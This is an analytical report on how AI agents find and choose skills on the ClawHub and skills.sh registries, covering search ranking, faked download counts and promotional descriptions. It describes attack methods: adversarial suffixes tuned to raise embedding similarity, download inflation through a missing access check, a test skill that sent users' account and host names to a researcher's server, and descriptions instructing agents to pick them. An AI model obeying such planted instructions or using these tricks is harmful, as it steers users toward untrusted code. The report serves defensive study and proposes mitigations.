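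ClawHub now includes entries mirrored from skills.sh, so a skill may pass through two registries before a third directory copies it. The safest time to check a skill is just before installation, when the agent's host has selected a source and can query it for the current verdict on the exact version or fingerprint.

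## How search matches skills to a query

An agent's host can check a skill's verdict only after a search has found the skill. ClawHub ranks search results by the words in a skill's name, the meaning of its text and its popularity. Publishers write both the name and the text. They can raise a skill's rank by adding text, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the model the registry uses to compare meanings, and a few extra downloads for a rival skill can sometimes cancel it.

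### Word matching and embeddings

Word matching compares the words in a query with the words in each listing. ClawHub splits names at punctuation, so "personal-map" contains the word "map", while "amap-jsapi-skill" contains only "amap", "jsapi" and "skill". A search for "map" therefore favours "personal-map", even though Amap is a mapping service.

This method handles proper names and model numbers well, according to *Search Relevance Tuning*, a guide by the search company Curiosity. It fails when the user and the publisher choose different words. Someone who searches for "arrange a call with Tom" wants a skill like calendar-helper, but the query and the skill's description share only the word "a".

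Embeddings deal with this problem. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The registry computes a list for each skill in advance. When a query arrives, it computes a list for the query and looks for the skills whose lists are closest.

Search usually measures closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers drawn as arrows. If every arrow has length 1, the software can compute this by multiplying the numbers in the same positions and adding the results. Suppose the query is (0.6, 0.8), calendar-helper is (0.8, 0.6) and a recipe skill is (0.8, −0.6). The query's similarity to calendar-helper is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and its similarity to the recipe skill is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

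A single list of numbers represents the whole text, so any sentence can change the list, including one unrelated to what the skill does. The embedding model includes such a sentence in its calculation even though a person reading the skill would skip it.

Many search engines combine both methods. Some add the two scores together. Others ignore the scores, because they are on different scales, and combine each result's positions in the two lists, a technique known as reciprocal rank fusion. Cloudflare's *Hybrid search and relevance boosting* (2026) describes a service that offers this option and also lets an operator favour results by date or another field.

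### ClawHub's order and the formula that imitates it

According to OpenClaw's documentation from June, ClawHub now ranks search results by embedding similarity, with extra points for exact words in the slug or display name and a small amount for popularity. Relevance counts for more than popularity in this ranking, and a precise name match can outrank a looser match with much more engagement. ClawHub's README, which names OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small as the embedding model, still describes search by embeddings "instead of brittle keywords".

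To imitate this order, Saha and colleagues used the following score:

score = word score + vector score + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The vector score is the embedding similarity. The logarithm makes each additional download count for less than the one before. Saha and colleagues do not give the logarithm's base, so the figures below assume natural logarithms, the default in most programming languages. With base 10, each figure would be a little under half as large.

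| Downloads | Points added to the score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.09 |
| 579 | 0.51 |
| 20,000 | 0.79 |

An average ClawHub skill has an estimated 579 downloads. VPNCentral's *ClawHub flaw let attackers fake download counts* reports that the security company Silverfort faked more than 20,000 downloads for a test skill in March 2026.

Suppose a skill has a vector score of 0.40 and its publisher adds text that raises the score by 16.4%, the average increase in the most successful version of the experiment. The skill gains 0.066 points. To gain as much from popularity, it would need about 2.3 times as many downloads, such as about 1,300 instead of 579. With a base-10 logarithm, it would need about 6.6 times as many.

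In this formula, popularity can outweigh relevance. A skill with 20,000 downloads has a lead of 0.28 over one with 579. If their word scores are equal, the less popular skill would need a vector score of 0.68 to overtake a rival at 0.40, a large difference in similarity.

Exact word matches in a skill's name count for much more. Wei Zhang's *How I Got 12 Number One Rankings on ClawHub in 5 Days* reports a test of more than 30 queries on the live search in March. Skills with the search term in their slug scored above 3.0, while others rarely scored above 2.0. Under the imitation formula, a skill would need about 268,000 times as many downloads to make up a one-point difference. ClawHub's statement is therefore convincing for exact name matches, but less convincing when two skills differ only in how closely their text resembles the query.

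OpenClaw has also changed the ranking since the experiment. Its documentation from early May described downloads as a small factor and tie-breaker, and mentioned no limit on their effect. The June version adds a cap on popularity but doesn't give its value. ClawHub's release notes of 18 May, *0.16.0* (2026), limit results to items with "match evidence", without defining the term. If it means matching words, a skill can no longer appear in the results through similarity alone.

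### The discovery experiment

Saha and colleagues tested embedding search on the same 100 popular skills they had started from in their test of ClawHub's checks, 20 each for email, travel, tax, health and prompts. To bring each skill closer to a short query such as "email" or "travel", they added about 20 tokens to the end of its SKILL.md and changed nothing else.

A program wrote these texts by trial and error. A small language model generated candidates for the next words, the embedding model scored the altered file with each one, and the program kept the best candidates and continued from there. This method needs only the embedding model's scores, not knowledge of its internal workings. The paper's examples are strings of loosely related or unrelated words that would make little sense to a reader.

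The team used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and two free models from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), one larger and one smaller. They counted a win if the altered skill scored higher than its original. They also ranked the altered skill against the 20 skills in its category.

If the added text had no effect, an average skill would rank in the top 3 about 15% of the time, in the top 5 about 25% and in the top 10 about 50%, because 20 skills fill 20 places.

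| Model used to write the text | Model used to rank | Beat its original | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | 86.1% | 56.0% | 65.0% | 80.0% |
| BAAI, larger | OpenAI | 80.2% | 13.9% | 26.7% | 50.5% |
| BAAI, smaller | OpenAI | 79.2% | 17.8% | 23.8% | 49.5% |
| BAAI, larger | The same model | 53.5% | 19.8% | 29.7% | 58.4% |
| BAAI, smaller | The same model | 44.6% | 14.9% | 28.7% | 52.5% |
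| OpenAI | BAAI, larger | 22.8% | 8.9% | 20.8% | 43.6% |

The attack clearly worked when the program wrote the text for OpenAI's model and the team used the same model to rank the skills. Altered skills rose an average of 6.69 places, and more than half reached the top 3. This result is also the most relevant to ClawHub, because its README names that model.

Texts written for the BAAI models were much less effective when OpenAI's model ranked them. The altered skills outscored their originals in about 80% of cases, close to the earlier 86%, but their scores rose by only about 1.3% on average. A skill can gain that much and still rank behind the same rivals, and the altered skills' places in the top 3, 5 and 10 were close to chance.

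The method had little effect even on the BAAI models. An embedding model that reads only the first part of a long file would ignore text added at the end, which may explain some of the difference, though Saha and colleagues do not discuss this. Another method, which uses the BAAI models' internal calculations to choose words, worked somewhat better. When OpenAI's model ranked the skills, between 58% and 63% of those altered this way reached the top 10.

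All the skills tested were already among the leading ones for their subject, so the experiment shows that a relevant skill can move up, but not that an unrelated one can appear in the results. The queries were also very general, and the paper does not test how the added text would perform on a more specific query, such as "compare train fares to Lyon" rather than "travel".

Similarity also depends on which text the registry embeds. Saha and colleagues embedded the whole SKILL.md. OpenClaw does not specify in its description of skill search what ClawHub embeds. If ClawHub embeds only the name and summary, text at the end of the file would not affect similarity.

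### Adding downloads to the test

Saha and colleagues then ranked skills with the formula that imitates ClawHub's. They gave each altered skill the average download count, 579, and it beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. A test of 100 skills can't produce that percentage. The smallest test that can has 58 cases, with 43 wins, so this test may have been smaller than the main experiment.

A win here again means a higher score than a baseline, not first place in a search. The paper does not give the baseline's download count. If each original skill kept its real downloads, the result would depend heavily on the category. The median travel skill in the sample had about 490 downloads, fewer than the 579 given to the altered skill. The median email skill had about 1,950, which would put it almost 0.10 points ahead of the altered skill. The added text in the example above gained only 0.066 points,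 so it would not have closed that gap.

The team also tested new skills, which have no download history. They followed downloads of the 50 newest skills on ClawHub for an hour and scored an altered version of each, starting from zero downloads. The altered versions won in 94% of cases at launch and 40% after an hour.

The shape of the logarithm probably explains most of this fall. At launch neither skill has any downloads, so the vector score determines their order. But the formula gives 0.09 points for the first two downloads, which is more than the added text gains in the example. If the altered skill still has no downloads, a rival can overtake it with just two. The added text therefore gives only a brief advantage unless the attacker can also obtain downloads, whether real or fake.

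### Search optimisation by honest publishers

Publishers of harmless skills also write text to rank well, and ClawHub encourages them to. OpenClaw advises publishers to put the exact terms users will search for in the display name, summary and tags, but advises against renaming a slug just to chase one query. One skill, skills.sh's *Skill Search Optimizer* (2026), teaches publishers how to write descriptions that rank well on ClawHub.

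Zhang reports that he published 13 video-editing skills and that only two of them appeared in search results for the first three days. He then changed their names and descriptions, but not what they did, and by the fifth day 12 of them ranked first for at least one search term.

One publisher's skill with the slug "auto-caption" reached first place for "auto caption" within six hours, with a score of 3.099. Another of his skills, which did the same job under a brand name, had stayed at about 1.7 for days. When he shortened one skill's display name from 70 characters to 30, that skill dropped out of the top 15 for every term it had ranked for. It returned within an hour after he restored the long name. These are one person's observations rather than a controlled test, but he reports the scores and in several cases changed one thing at a time.

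The two captioning skills differ by about 1.4 points, which is roughly 20 times the gain from the added text in the worked example. The two figures come from different set-ups, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but a hostile publisher who wants to rank well on ClawHub would probably do better to choose a good name than to append strange words to a file. If calendar-helper secretly copied every invitation to its publisher, its name and description could still be accurate but incomplete, and no search engine could detect from them that the skill was hostile.

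Honest publishers also want to rank higher, so it is hard to define manipulation by that motive. A more useful test is whether the text would help someone who had already found the skill. "Auto-caption" passes because it tells the reader what the skill does. A string of unrelated words at the end of SKILL.md fails. Zhang's long display names are in between. He calls one of them ugly, but it lists real functions.

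Duplicates are harder to judge because each listing may be accurate, but together they take up places in the results that other publishers' skills could have had. Zhang, for example, published separate skills with keyword slugs to cover searches where his brand-name skills could not rank well. A registry could group one publisher's near-identical skills into a single result without judging anyone's wording.

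### Limiting the text and strengthening the search

The simplest defence is to embed less text. If a registry indexed only the name and description, nothing in the body of SKILL.md could affect the ranking. The main drawback is that a skill would be harder to find by a function that only the body mentions. An attacker could still add words to the description, and 20 tokens might change the embedding more there, because they would make up a much larger share of a short description than of a whole file. But anyone who read the listing would see them.

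Saha and colleagues recommend "robust retrieval", meaning search that is hard to manipulate in this way, but they did not test a particular design. They found that text written for one embedding model had little effect under another, which suggests that a registry could rank skills with two different models and treat a skill as suspect if it does well under only one. Indexing would then take more computation, and an attacker who knew both models could still write text for the combination.

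A registry could also look for added text that makes no sense. This would probably catch the examples in the paper, but not text that an attacker had made readable. Hiding the scores wouldn't help much, because anyone who knows which embedding model a registry uses can run the trials on their own copy or through the model's public service, without querying the registry.

Giving popularity more weight makes it harder for an unknown skill to rank highly through wording alone. The Go programming language's package search engine had a related problem, because obscure packages could fill the top of the embedding results. *internal/postgres*, a note on a code change, describes the solution, in which the engine finds the packages closest in meaning and then reorders them by a score that includes popularity.

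The drawback is that popular items stay popular, because a higher ranking brings more installations, which raise the ranking further. *Plugin Search Algorithm Creates Barriers for New Plugin Discoverability*, a complaint about the WordPress plugin directory, argues that plugins with thousands of installations become "functionally invisible" beside older ones with far more. Popularity weighting also rewards anyone who can fake downloads. ClawHub's cap is a reasonable compromise because it limits the effect of very large counts, real or fake, while leaving popularity some influence.

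An agent looking for a specific skill can avoid ranking. ClawHub has an exact search mode that, according to OpenClaw, returns only skills whose slug matches the query. Several publishers can use the same slug, so the agent still has to check the owner.

### Giving a reason for each rank

Saha and colleagues also want registries to show why a skill ranked where it did. ClawHub's search returns only one number for each result, so users can't tell whether a skill came first because its name matched, its text resembled the query or many people had downloaded it.

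A search engine can return the parts of a score along with the total. Claustrum's *Search Ranking (Hybrid)*, the documentation of a small search project, describes a debugging mode that lists the word score, the vector score and each adjustment. For calendar-helper, a registry might show that the name matched "calendar", that the text had a similarity of 0.45 and that downloads added 0.51. A reviewer could then look for skills with high similarity but no matching words in the name or description, a pattern that text hidden in the body might produce.

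Honest publishers would also benefit from seeing how search matches and ranks their skills. One night in March, Zhang's skills lost ten of their twelve first-place rankings on ClawHub, and he had to read its source code to find a likely cause. In *ClawHub Just Changed Its Search Algorithm*, he attributes the loss to a change that made the search look for an exact slug match first. The two skills that kept their places had the search term in their slug. He regained the other places by publishing new versions that changed only the version number. He has since asked for a page that shows publishers which queries match their skills and where they rank.

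Publishing the reasons would also help people who want to manipulate the ranking. The added risk seems small, because Zhang worked out the main rules from a few dozen queries and ClawHub's code is already public. Go also publishes its scoring code, which multiplies text relevance by the logarithm of a package's popularity and applies fixed penalties, such as multiplying the score by 0.8 if the package lacks a standard module file.

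A breakdown of a skill's score can show a similarity of 0.45 but not which words produced it. A registry could find out by removing one passage at a time, recomputing the embedding and measuring how far the similarity falls. If the last 20 tokens of the file produced most of a skill's similarity to "calendar", a reviewer would know to inspect them.

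## Download counts and leaderboards

Popularity adds only a small, capped amount to ClawHub's search score, but it determines the entire order of the leaderboard on skills.sh. Users also see the download counts and may take a high count as a sign of safety. In early 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly and the security company Silverfort each used fake downloads to push a test skill to the top of a ClawHub ranking, and real users then downloaded both skills.

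### What the counts measure

ClawHub counts a download when someone fetches a skill's files, and an install when a user's command-line tool reports installing the skill. A star is a bookmark from a logged-in user. None of these shows that the skill worked, or even that anyone ran it.

| Count | What the registry counts | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads on ClawHub | Each account or internet address, at most once a day | Interest from people or programs |
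| All-time installs on ClawHub | Logged-in users who have reported an install | How many accounts have tried the skill |
| Current installs on ClawHub | The same users, except those who deleted their data | Almost the same as all-time installs |
| Installs on skills.sh | Anonymous reports, with repeats removed each hour | Installation activity |
| Stars on ClawHub | Logged-in users who bookmarked the skill | Interest or approval |
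| Trending skills on ClawHub | Installs in the past seven days | Recent growth |

A skill can have far more downloads than reported installs. tjefferson's *Clawhub Skills Stats*, a skill for looking up these counts, had 396 downloads but only one reported install. ClawHub doesn't count installs by users who are logged out or have turned reporting off, and some downloads probably come from programs that copy or scan the registry. The listing doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

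The name "current installs" is misleading because, as OpenClaw's *Telemetry* explains, removing a skill does not lower the count. A user who tried calendar-helper once and deleted it still counts as a current user. ClawHub used to measure this better. The May version of *Telemetry* describes a tool that sent a full list of a user's installed skills each time the user ran a synchronisation command. ClawHub subtracted skills that had disappeared from the list and stopped counting installations that had not been reported for 120 days. The newer method collects less information about users' computers, but it can't distinguish skills people keep from ones they abandon.

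Stars can also mislead, because skills.sh shows the GitHub stars of the whole repository that contains a skill, and a repository can hold many other things. The skills.sh page for *clawhub-convex*, a skill in ClawHub's own repository, shows 9,100 stars and one install.

Trending lists rank skills by recent activity, which helps users find new ones, but a short burst of false activity can have a large effect. ClawHub ranks trending plugins by their downloads plus three times their net installs, counted over only 24 hours.

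### How the registries remove repeats

OpenClaw counts unique identities per day to stop one person from raising a count by downloading a skill repeatedly. ClawHub identifies logged-in users by account and everyone else by IP address.

skills.sh removes repeats by the hour. According to skills.sh's *Privacy*, each install report contains the skill's identifier, the name of the agent, an approximate time and a short fingerprint. The fingerprint comes from the user's internet address and technical details of the connection. skills.sh uses it to discard repeats and then deletes it, so the site can't recognise the same computer an hour later. This protects privacy, but a company's test server that reinstalls a skill all day could add 24 installs without anyone meaning to cheat. On the other hand, several colleagues who share an office connection may count as one user.

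It is also unclear whose installs skills.sh counts. Vercel describes the reports as opt-in, but its privacy page gives instructions for opting out. The leaderboard covers most of the tool's users if reporting is on by default, but if users have to turn it on, it covers a smaller group that may have different preferences.

### O'Reilly's 4,000 false downloads

In January 2026, O'Reilly published a skill on ClawHub called "What Would Elon Do", advertised as helping people think like Elon Musk. He told The Stack that he was able to raise its download count to over 4,000 because the registry neither limited requests nor checked for repeat downloads by the same person. The skill topped the download chart. It contained no harmful code and showed users a message that they had been hacked "harmlessly", according to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*.

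Paubox's *malicious crypto skills compromise openclaw ai assistant users* reports that 16 developers in seven countries downloaded the skill within eight hours. The Stack, which interviewed O'Reilly, also mentions seven countries but gives no number of people, so the figure of 16 is less certain than the rest of the account. Sixteen developers in eight hours would still be notable for a novelty skill from an unknown publisher, although some of them might have found it without the false downloads.

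As a fix, O'Reilly suggested counting at most five downloads of a skill per IP address per hour, in a change he submitted to ClawHub's code on 26 January under his GitHub name (orlyjamie, 2026). He warned that an attacker could get around this limit by using many addresses, since anyone can download a skill anonymously. He therefore recommended giving downloads less prominence than stars and installs, which require a login.

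The limit he proposed would have allowed 120 false downloads a day from each address, so an attacker with 34 addresses could still have produced 4,000 in a day. Under ClawHub's present rule, which is much stricter, the attacker would need 4,000 different accounts or addresses, or 400 over ten days. Under the hourly rule on skills.sh, 167 different fingerprints could produce 4,000 false installs in a day.

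ClawHub did not fully follow O'Reilly's advice about prominence. Users and programs can still sort skills by downloads or stars, but the options for sorting by installs now sort by downloads instead. A program that requests the most-installed skills therefore gets the most-downloaded ones, ranked by the count O'Reilly considered least trustworthy.

### Silverfort's test with an email and calendar skill

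By March, ClawHub limited how quickly users could download skills and ignored repeat downloads within an hour. Silverfort found that it could bypass both protections and raise the download count because one function lacked an access check. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a skill the company published for managing Outlook email and calendars. The skill also sent the user's account name and the computer's network name to a server that Silverfort controlled.

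The researchers requested more than 20,000 false downloads, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over the next six days, they recorded about 3,900 executions in more than 50 cities, including executions at several public companies. They reported the fault on 16 March, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in under 24 hours.

The 3,900 executions may have come from fewer than 3,900 people, since the skill contacted the server when it ran and one person could have run it several times. Silverfort could have estimated the number of affected users from the names it collected, but its report doesn't include an estimate.

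The experiment also doesn't show how many executions the higher rank caused. Silverfort had no control group, such as a similar skill with an honest download count. Many people want help with email and calendars, so the skill might have attracted some users from a lower position. The false downloads also raised both the skill's position and its displayed count, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A better test would publish several equivalent harmless skills, randomly choose which ones to promote, and vary their position and displayed count separately.

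Silverfort has a reason to emphasise the danger, because it sells security products and its report recommends its own plugin for checking skills before installation. But OpenClaw's quick fix supports the report's central claim that outsiders could change the ranking.

Silverfort then asked an OpenClaw agent to find a skill for email and calendar tasks. The agent chose the test skill and explained that it had the highest score. This is only one reported trial, and the reason a model gives for its choice may not be the real one. Still, the result suggests that hiding download counts from people would not be enough to protect agents, because the search score the agent received already included the false downloads.

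### Evidence that popular skills are safer

Popularity could still be useful if harmful skills rarely attract many users. The technical report *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026) found much lower rates of security problems among the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh than across ClawHub.

| Scanner finding | Top 100 on skills.sh | All of ClawHub |
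|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0% | 2.6% |
| Malicious code | 0% | 5.3% |
| Suspicious downloads | 0% | 10.9% |
| Use of untrusted outside content | 9.0% | 17.7% |
| Poor handling of passwords or keys | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| Direct access to money | 2.0% | 8.7% |

The first three are the team's critical categories. If the top 100 skills had ClawHub's overall rate of critical findings, 13.4%, the chance of finding none would be less than one in a million, so luck does not explain the difference.

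Popularity might not explain it either. The comparison is between the most popular part of one registry and all of another, and the two registries attract different publishers and have different rules. To isolate the effect of popularity, the researchers would have to compare popular and unpopular skills on the same registry. They acknowledge that they did not scan all of skills.sh and that this makes the two registries difficult to compare.

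The scanner may also have missed harmful skills among the top 100, which the researchers treated as legitimate when they calculated its false alarm rate. It gave none of them a critical warning, so it raised no critical false alarms, but that doesn't prove every skill was safe. The team reports that its critical detectors caught 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills. However, reviewers found those skills by checking ones the scanner had already flagged, so that rate probably overstates how well it would detect new attacks.

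Rotifer found that 17 of the 50 most-downloaded skills on ClawHub (34%) were labeled "suspicious", including the top skill, which had 311,000 downloads. In later data from Koc and colleagues, the rate across the registry was almost 38%. The comparison is rough, and fifty skills are too few for a precise estimate, but these figures give little reason to think that a high download count on ClawHub makes a warning less likely.

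Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* describes a malicious skill that appeared on the registry's front page before its removal. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues saw many malicious skills with significant download counts and warn users not to treat popularity as a substitute for security.

### How a useful signal stops working

A download count can be good evidence until people try to manipulate it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. In the earlier example, a registry has 9,800 honest skills and 200 malicious ones. If 5% of the honest skills and 1% of the malicious ones naturally reach 4,000 downloads, 2 of the 492 skills at that level are malicious, or 0.4%. If 50 other malicious skills then reach the same level through false downloads, the malicious share rises to 52 of 542, or 9.6%.

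| | Honest skills above 4,000 | Malicious skills above 4,000 | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before manipulation | 490 | 2 | 0.4% |
| After manipulation | 490 | 52 | 9.6% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an average skill has a 2% chance of being malicious. A popular skill is about five times less likely than average to be malicious before the manipulation, and almost five times more likely afterwards. This is why an audit of popular skills can go out of date quickly. The risk depends mainly on how easily someone can fake popularity, and in January O'Reilly could do so with almost no effort.

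### Alternatives to raw counts

Registries could count only verified users, as O'Reilly suggested when he preferred installs and stars to downloads. An attacker would then need another account for each false install. But totals would also be much smaller. If a typical skill has only a handful of reported installs, a few dozen false accounts might make a skill trend. OpenClaw could apply its minimum account age for publishers to the users whose installs it counts, though attackers could create accounts in advance.

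A publisher's history is harder to fake quickly. Someone who has maintained ten useful skills for two years has more to lose than someone who joined yesterday. A registry could reasonably consider this, but O'Reilly told 404 Media that an attacker who takes over a developer's account also inherits its reputation, downloads and stars. So although history is good evidence of a publisher's past conduct, it does little to show that the same person still controls the account. Considering history also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

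Another approach is to judge skills by their results. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey of research on skill libraries, notes that agents can use skills often without benefiting much from them. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to determine whether a skill helped.

SkillsVote divides an agent's work into small tasks, each with one objective and at most one associated skill, then judges whether each task succeeded and why. If an agent with the calendar-helper skill books a meeting, SkillsVote credits the skill only if the agent followed its instructions rather than working out its own method. It also considers whether the computer's set-up or a faulty test affected the result. It changes its skill library only when a task succeeds and the agent discovers something that other agents could reuse.

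SkillsVote was tested on coding benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Starting with an empty library and learning as it went, it raised the success rates of three OpenAI models by 0.9 to 2.6 percentage points. The smallest gain was only four more successes in 445 attempts. A simpler method that turned completed work into skills without deciding what deserved credit did equally well with GPT-5.2 but lowered the scores of the other two models.

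SkillsVote also recommended skills from a fixed library of 10,000 curated open-source ones. This raised the two weaker models' scores by about four points but lowered GPT-5.5's by 1.7 points overall and by ten points on the hardest tasks. A rating based on one model's results may therefore mislead people who use another.

Liu and colleagues designed SkillsVote to manage a library and did not test it as a public rating system with hostile publishers. To use it, registries would also need prompts and records of what agents do, which skills.sh and ClawHub do not collect and many users would object to sharing. Agents could send only their conclusions, but attackers could then submit false ones. Most importantly, the system measures whether a skill is useful, not whether it is safe. A version of calendar-helper that schedules every meeting perfectly while copying the invitations to its publisher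 could earn an excellent rating.

Registries can also limit how much credit a skill receives for downloads, both in total and per day. ClawHub caps the effect of popularity, but a new skill can still benefit from false downloads until it reaches the cap. A daily limit would slow that gain. If ClawHub's ranking had counted at most 100 new downloads per skill per day, Silverfort's 20,000 false downloads would have taken 200 days to have their full effect. The registry could have used that time to investigate the sudden increase and remove them.

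The main drawback is that a legitimate skill that suddenly becomes popular would also rise slowly. This seems acceptable for an open registry, especially since users can still find new skills by sorting ClawHub's catalogue by date. The limit would also have to apply to the displayed count, because a skill showing 20,000 downloads would look trustworthy even further down the page.

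## How agents choose among the skills they find

An agent must pick a skill from its search results and, after installing it, decide when to use it. Both choices depend heavily on a description written by the skill's publisher. Experiments consistently find that promotional wording can sway these choices, but the size of the effect varies with the model, the order of the list and how much the candidates differ.

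### Installing a skill and loading it

An agent choosing a skill to install compares short search listings from strangers, though it can also request scanner verdicts or read the files first. Whether a person can stop the installation depends on the host. Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) note in *Skill Roulette* that OpenAI's Codex emphasises approval requirements, while the open-source coding agent Pi leaves permission prompts to extensions.

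An agent chooses which skill to load by comparing the names and descriptions of the skills it already has. It normally sees no popularity count or verdict at this point, and nobody has to approve the choice. It may load nothing. Lee and colleagues cite a test in which 64 of 600 skills had descriptions that failed to get an agent to load them. They also calculate that if a job needs four skills and the agent has an independent 60% chance of loading each, it will load all four about 13% of the time.

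An agent can't load a hostile skill until someone has installed it, so the installation choice matters more for security. But approving an installation doesn't determine which tasks the skill will handle. If calendar-helper's description also mentions email, the agent may load it for an email task even though the user installed another skill for that purpose.

### The experiment with paired skills

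Saha and colleagues tested how wording affects an agent's choice between two skills that do the same thing. They made four copies of each of their 100 popular ClawHub skills and added a different sentence to each copy's description: an exaggeration of the skill's abilities, an instruction to choose it, a claim that it was actively maintained, and an assurance that it was secure.

A language model wrote five user requests to suit each skill. For each request, an agent called Hermes had to choose between the original skill and an altered copy. With 100 skills, four altered copies of each and five requests per skill, this made 2,000 trials for each of four models.

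All four models favoured the altered copies, choosing them in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with 50% for a random choice. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B both averaged above 80%, so GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 must have averaged less than about 75% between them. Exaggeration and direct instructions had the strongest effects, but claims about maintenance and security also worked.

The altered copies contained no harmful instructions, so the experiment measures only their influence on the agent's choice, not the damage a malicious skill could do. Hermes could also read the skills' contents before choosing, which makes the test more like choosing which skill to load than picking one from a registry's search results.

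### Order, names and neutral text

The gap is too large to be luck across 8,000 trials, but the experiment's design might explain part of it. Saha and colleagues do not report randomising the order of the two skills, and the altered copy comes first in their published example of a trial.

A tool's position in a list can strongly affect whether a model uses it. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 pairs of identical tools. The model correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. If the altered skill always came first, it might have been chosen in about 80% of trials even without the added sentence. One example doesn't establish that it always came first, or that Hermes presented the skills in the listed order.

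The names may also have influenced the result. Saha and colleagues describe the added sentence as the only difference, but the altered copies in their examples also have names ending in "pro", which an agent could take as a sign of a better version. They do not report trying a neutral sentence, so the extra length could explain some of the effect.

*PrivacySkills* (2026) studies how privacy guidance affects an agent's choice of data source. To control for position and description, it puts each of the three competing skills in each position equally often and gives them neutral descriptions of matching length.

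### Experiments with tool descriptions

Faghih and colleagues studied tools instead of skills. They gave each of ten models a choice between an original tool and one with an edited description, and ran the main comparisons in both orders, which removes the advantage of coming first. Faghih and Feizi later worked on the skill experiment, so the two studies are not fully independent.

| Change to the description | Edited tool used correctly | Original tool used correctly |
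|---|---|---|
| Assertions that the tool works best or deserves priority | 81.8% | 7.3% |
| Claim of active maintenance | 61.8% | 30.5% |
| Name of a well-known company or person | 55.1% | 39.4% |
| Example of how to use the tool | 53.2% | 31.5% |
| Popularity figures | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| Professional tone | 46.6% | 44.0% |

The percentages in a row may not add up to 100 because a model could use both tools or neither. The team also tried adding a nearly neutral sentence stating that people contribute to the tool. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool in 55.0% of cases and the original in 46.5%, while Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no preference. Extra text alone therefore seems to have a small effect, and most of the larger effects probably come from what the text claims.

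In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) used neutral filler to make the descriptions similar in length and again ran both orders. Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of choices by 44 percentage points with GPT-5.4-nano and 43 with GPT-5.4-mini. A superlative alone added 31 and 39 points, respectively, while a promise of happy users added about 6 and 4. The average in Saha and colleagues' skill experiment, 27.6 points above chance, falls within the range for single kinds of praise. Their result is therefore plausible, although the missing controls leave its exact size uncertain. Wang calls the new figures provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases.

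Models from different companies can choose skills differently. In an earlier exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the more promotional listing in 68% of trials, compared with 95% for DeepSeek-V3. Claude also tended to choose the second of two neutral listings, while the other models tended to choose the first. The promotional listings in this test were also longer and included words about capability, so the percentages do not show the effect of praise alone.

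It is also unclear whether larger models are harder to sway. Saha and colleagues suggest that they are easier to sway, but *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for tool choice. None of these experiments included the strongest models of autumn 2026. Lee and colleagues have planned 20,400 trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, in which the agent will have up to 140 other skills available. The trials will mainly test whether an agent loads a relevant skill, so they may reveal little about the effect of promotional claims.

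### From two candidates to ten

When two skills are nearly identical, an agent has little basis for choosing between them except the added boast. If it were choosing among ten different skills, some would suit the task better than others, and a better match could outweigh the boast. Blankenstein and colleagues had seven models choose among five equivalent tools, and the strongest influence they identified was how closely a tool's description matched the request.

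More candidates also reduce any one skill's share. At 77.6%, the agent chose the altered copy about 3.5 times as often as the original. If the sentence gave the skill the same advantage over each of nine equally suitable rivals, the agent would choose that skill about 28% of the time instead of 10%.

In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how agents choose among seven skills from the same field. Adding task-related wording to one skill's description raised its share of selections from 15.4% to 27.4%, averaged over eight models, mostly small but including GPT-5.1. The share reached 63.5% when the user also reused a prompt that the attacker had written to match the description. This second attack is harder to carry out because the attacker has to get both the skill and the prompt to the same person.

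When Badhe and Tiwari gave an agent five candidate skills, it chose a malicious skill in 45.64% of cases if the description contained a fake recommendation, compared with 9.88% if the description resembled those of legitimate skills. Direct instructions to the agent succeeded in only 4.69% of cases, although Saha and colleagues found instructions among the most effective additions. Different wording or models could explain the disagreement. Badhe and Tiwari name Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model in one part of their paper and Gemini 1.5 Flash in another, so it is unclear whether their result applies to a recent model.

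Wang's experiment helps show when praise in a tool's description outweighs suitability. Neither OpenAI model ever chose a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however strong the praise. Unsuitable numerical limits were harder to catch. In one request, for a meeting with 40 people, one of the two calendar tools could invite only five. GPT-5.4-nano chose that tool in 5% of trials without praise and 35% with it, while GPT-5.4-mini never did. An agent is therefore unlikely to choose a skill meant for an unrelated task, but it may well choose one of the right kind that can't meet the request.

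### When a persuasive description is true

Suppose the publisher of a skill called calendar-helper truthfully advertises that it is actively maintained, with regular fixes. The claim helps anyone choosing a skill, and banning it would punish an honest publisher. But a rival publisher may maintain its skill equally well without mentioning it. An agent that then prefers calendar-helper because of the claim is rewarding its publisher for advertising the maintenance.

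Agents may also give true claims no more weight than empty ones, which would leave accurate publishers with little advantage over boastful ones. In Wang's experiment, a verifiable specification helped a tool about as much as a single superlative. In the exploratory test, adding invented statistics and endorsements to promotional text made almost no difference.

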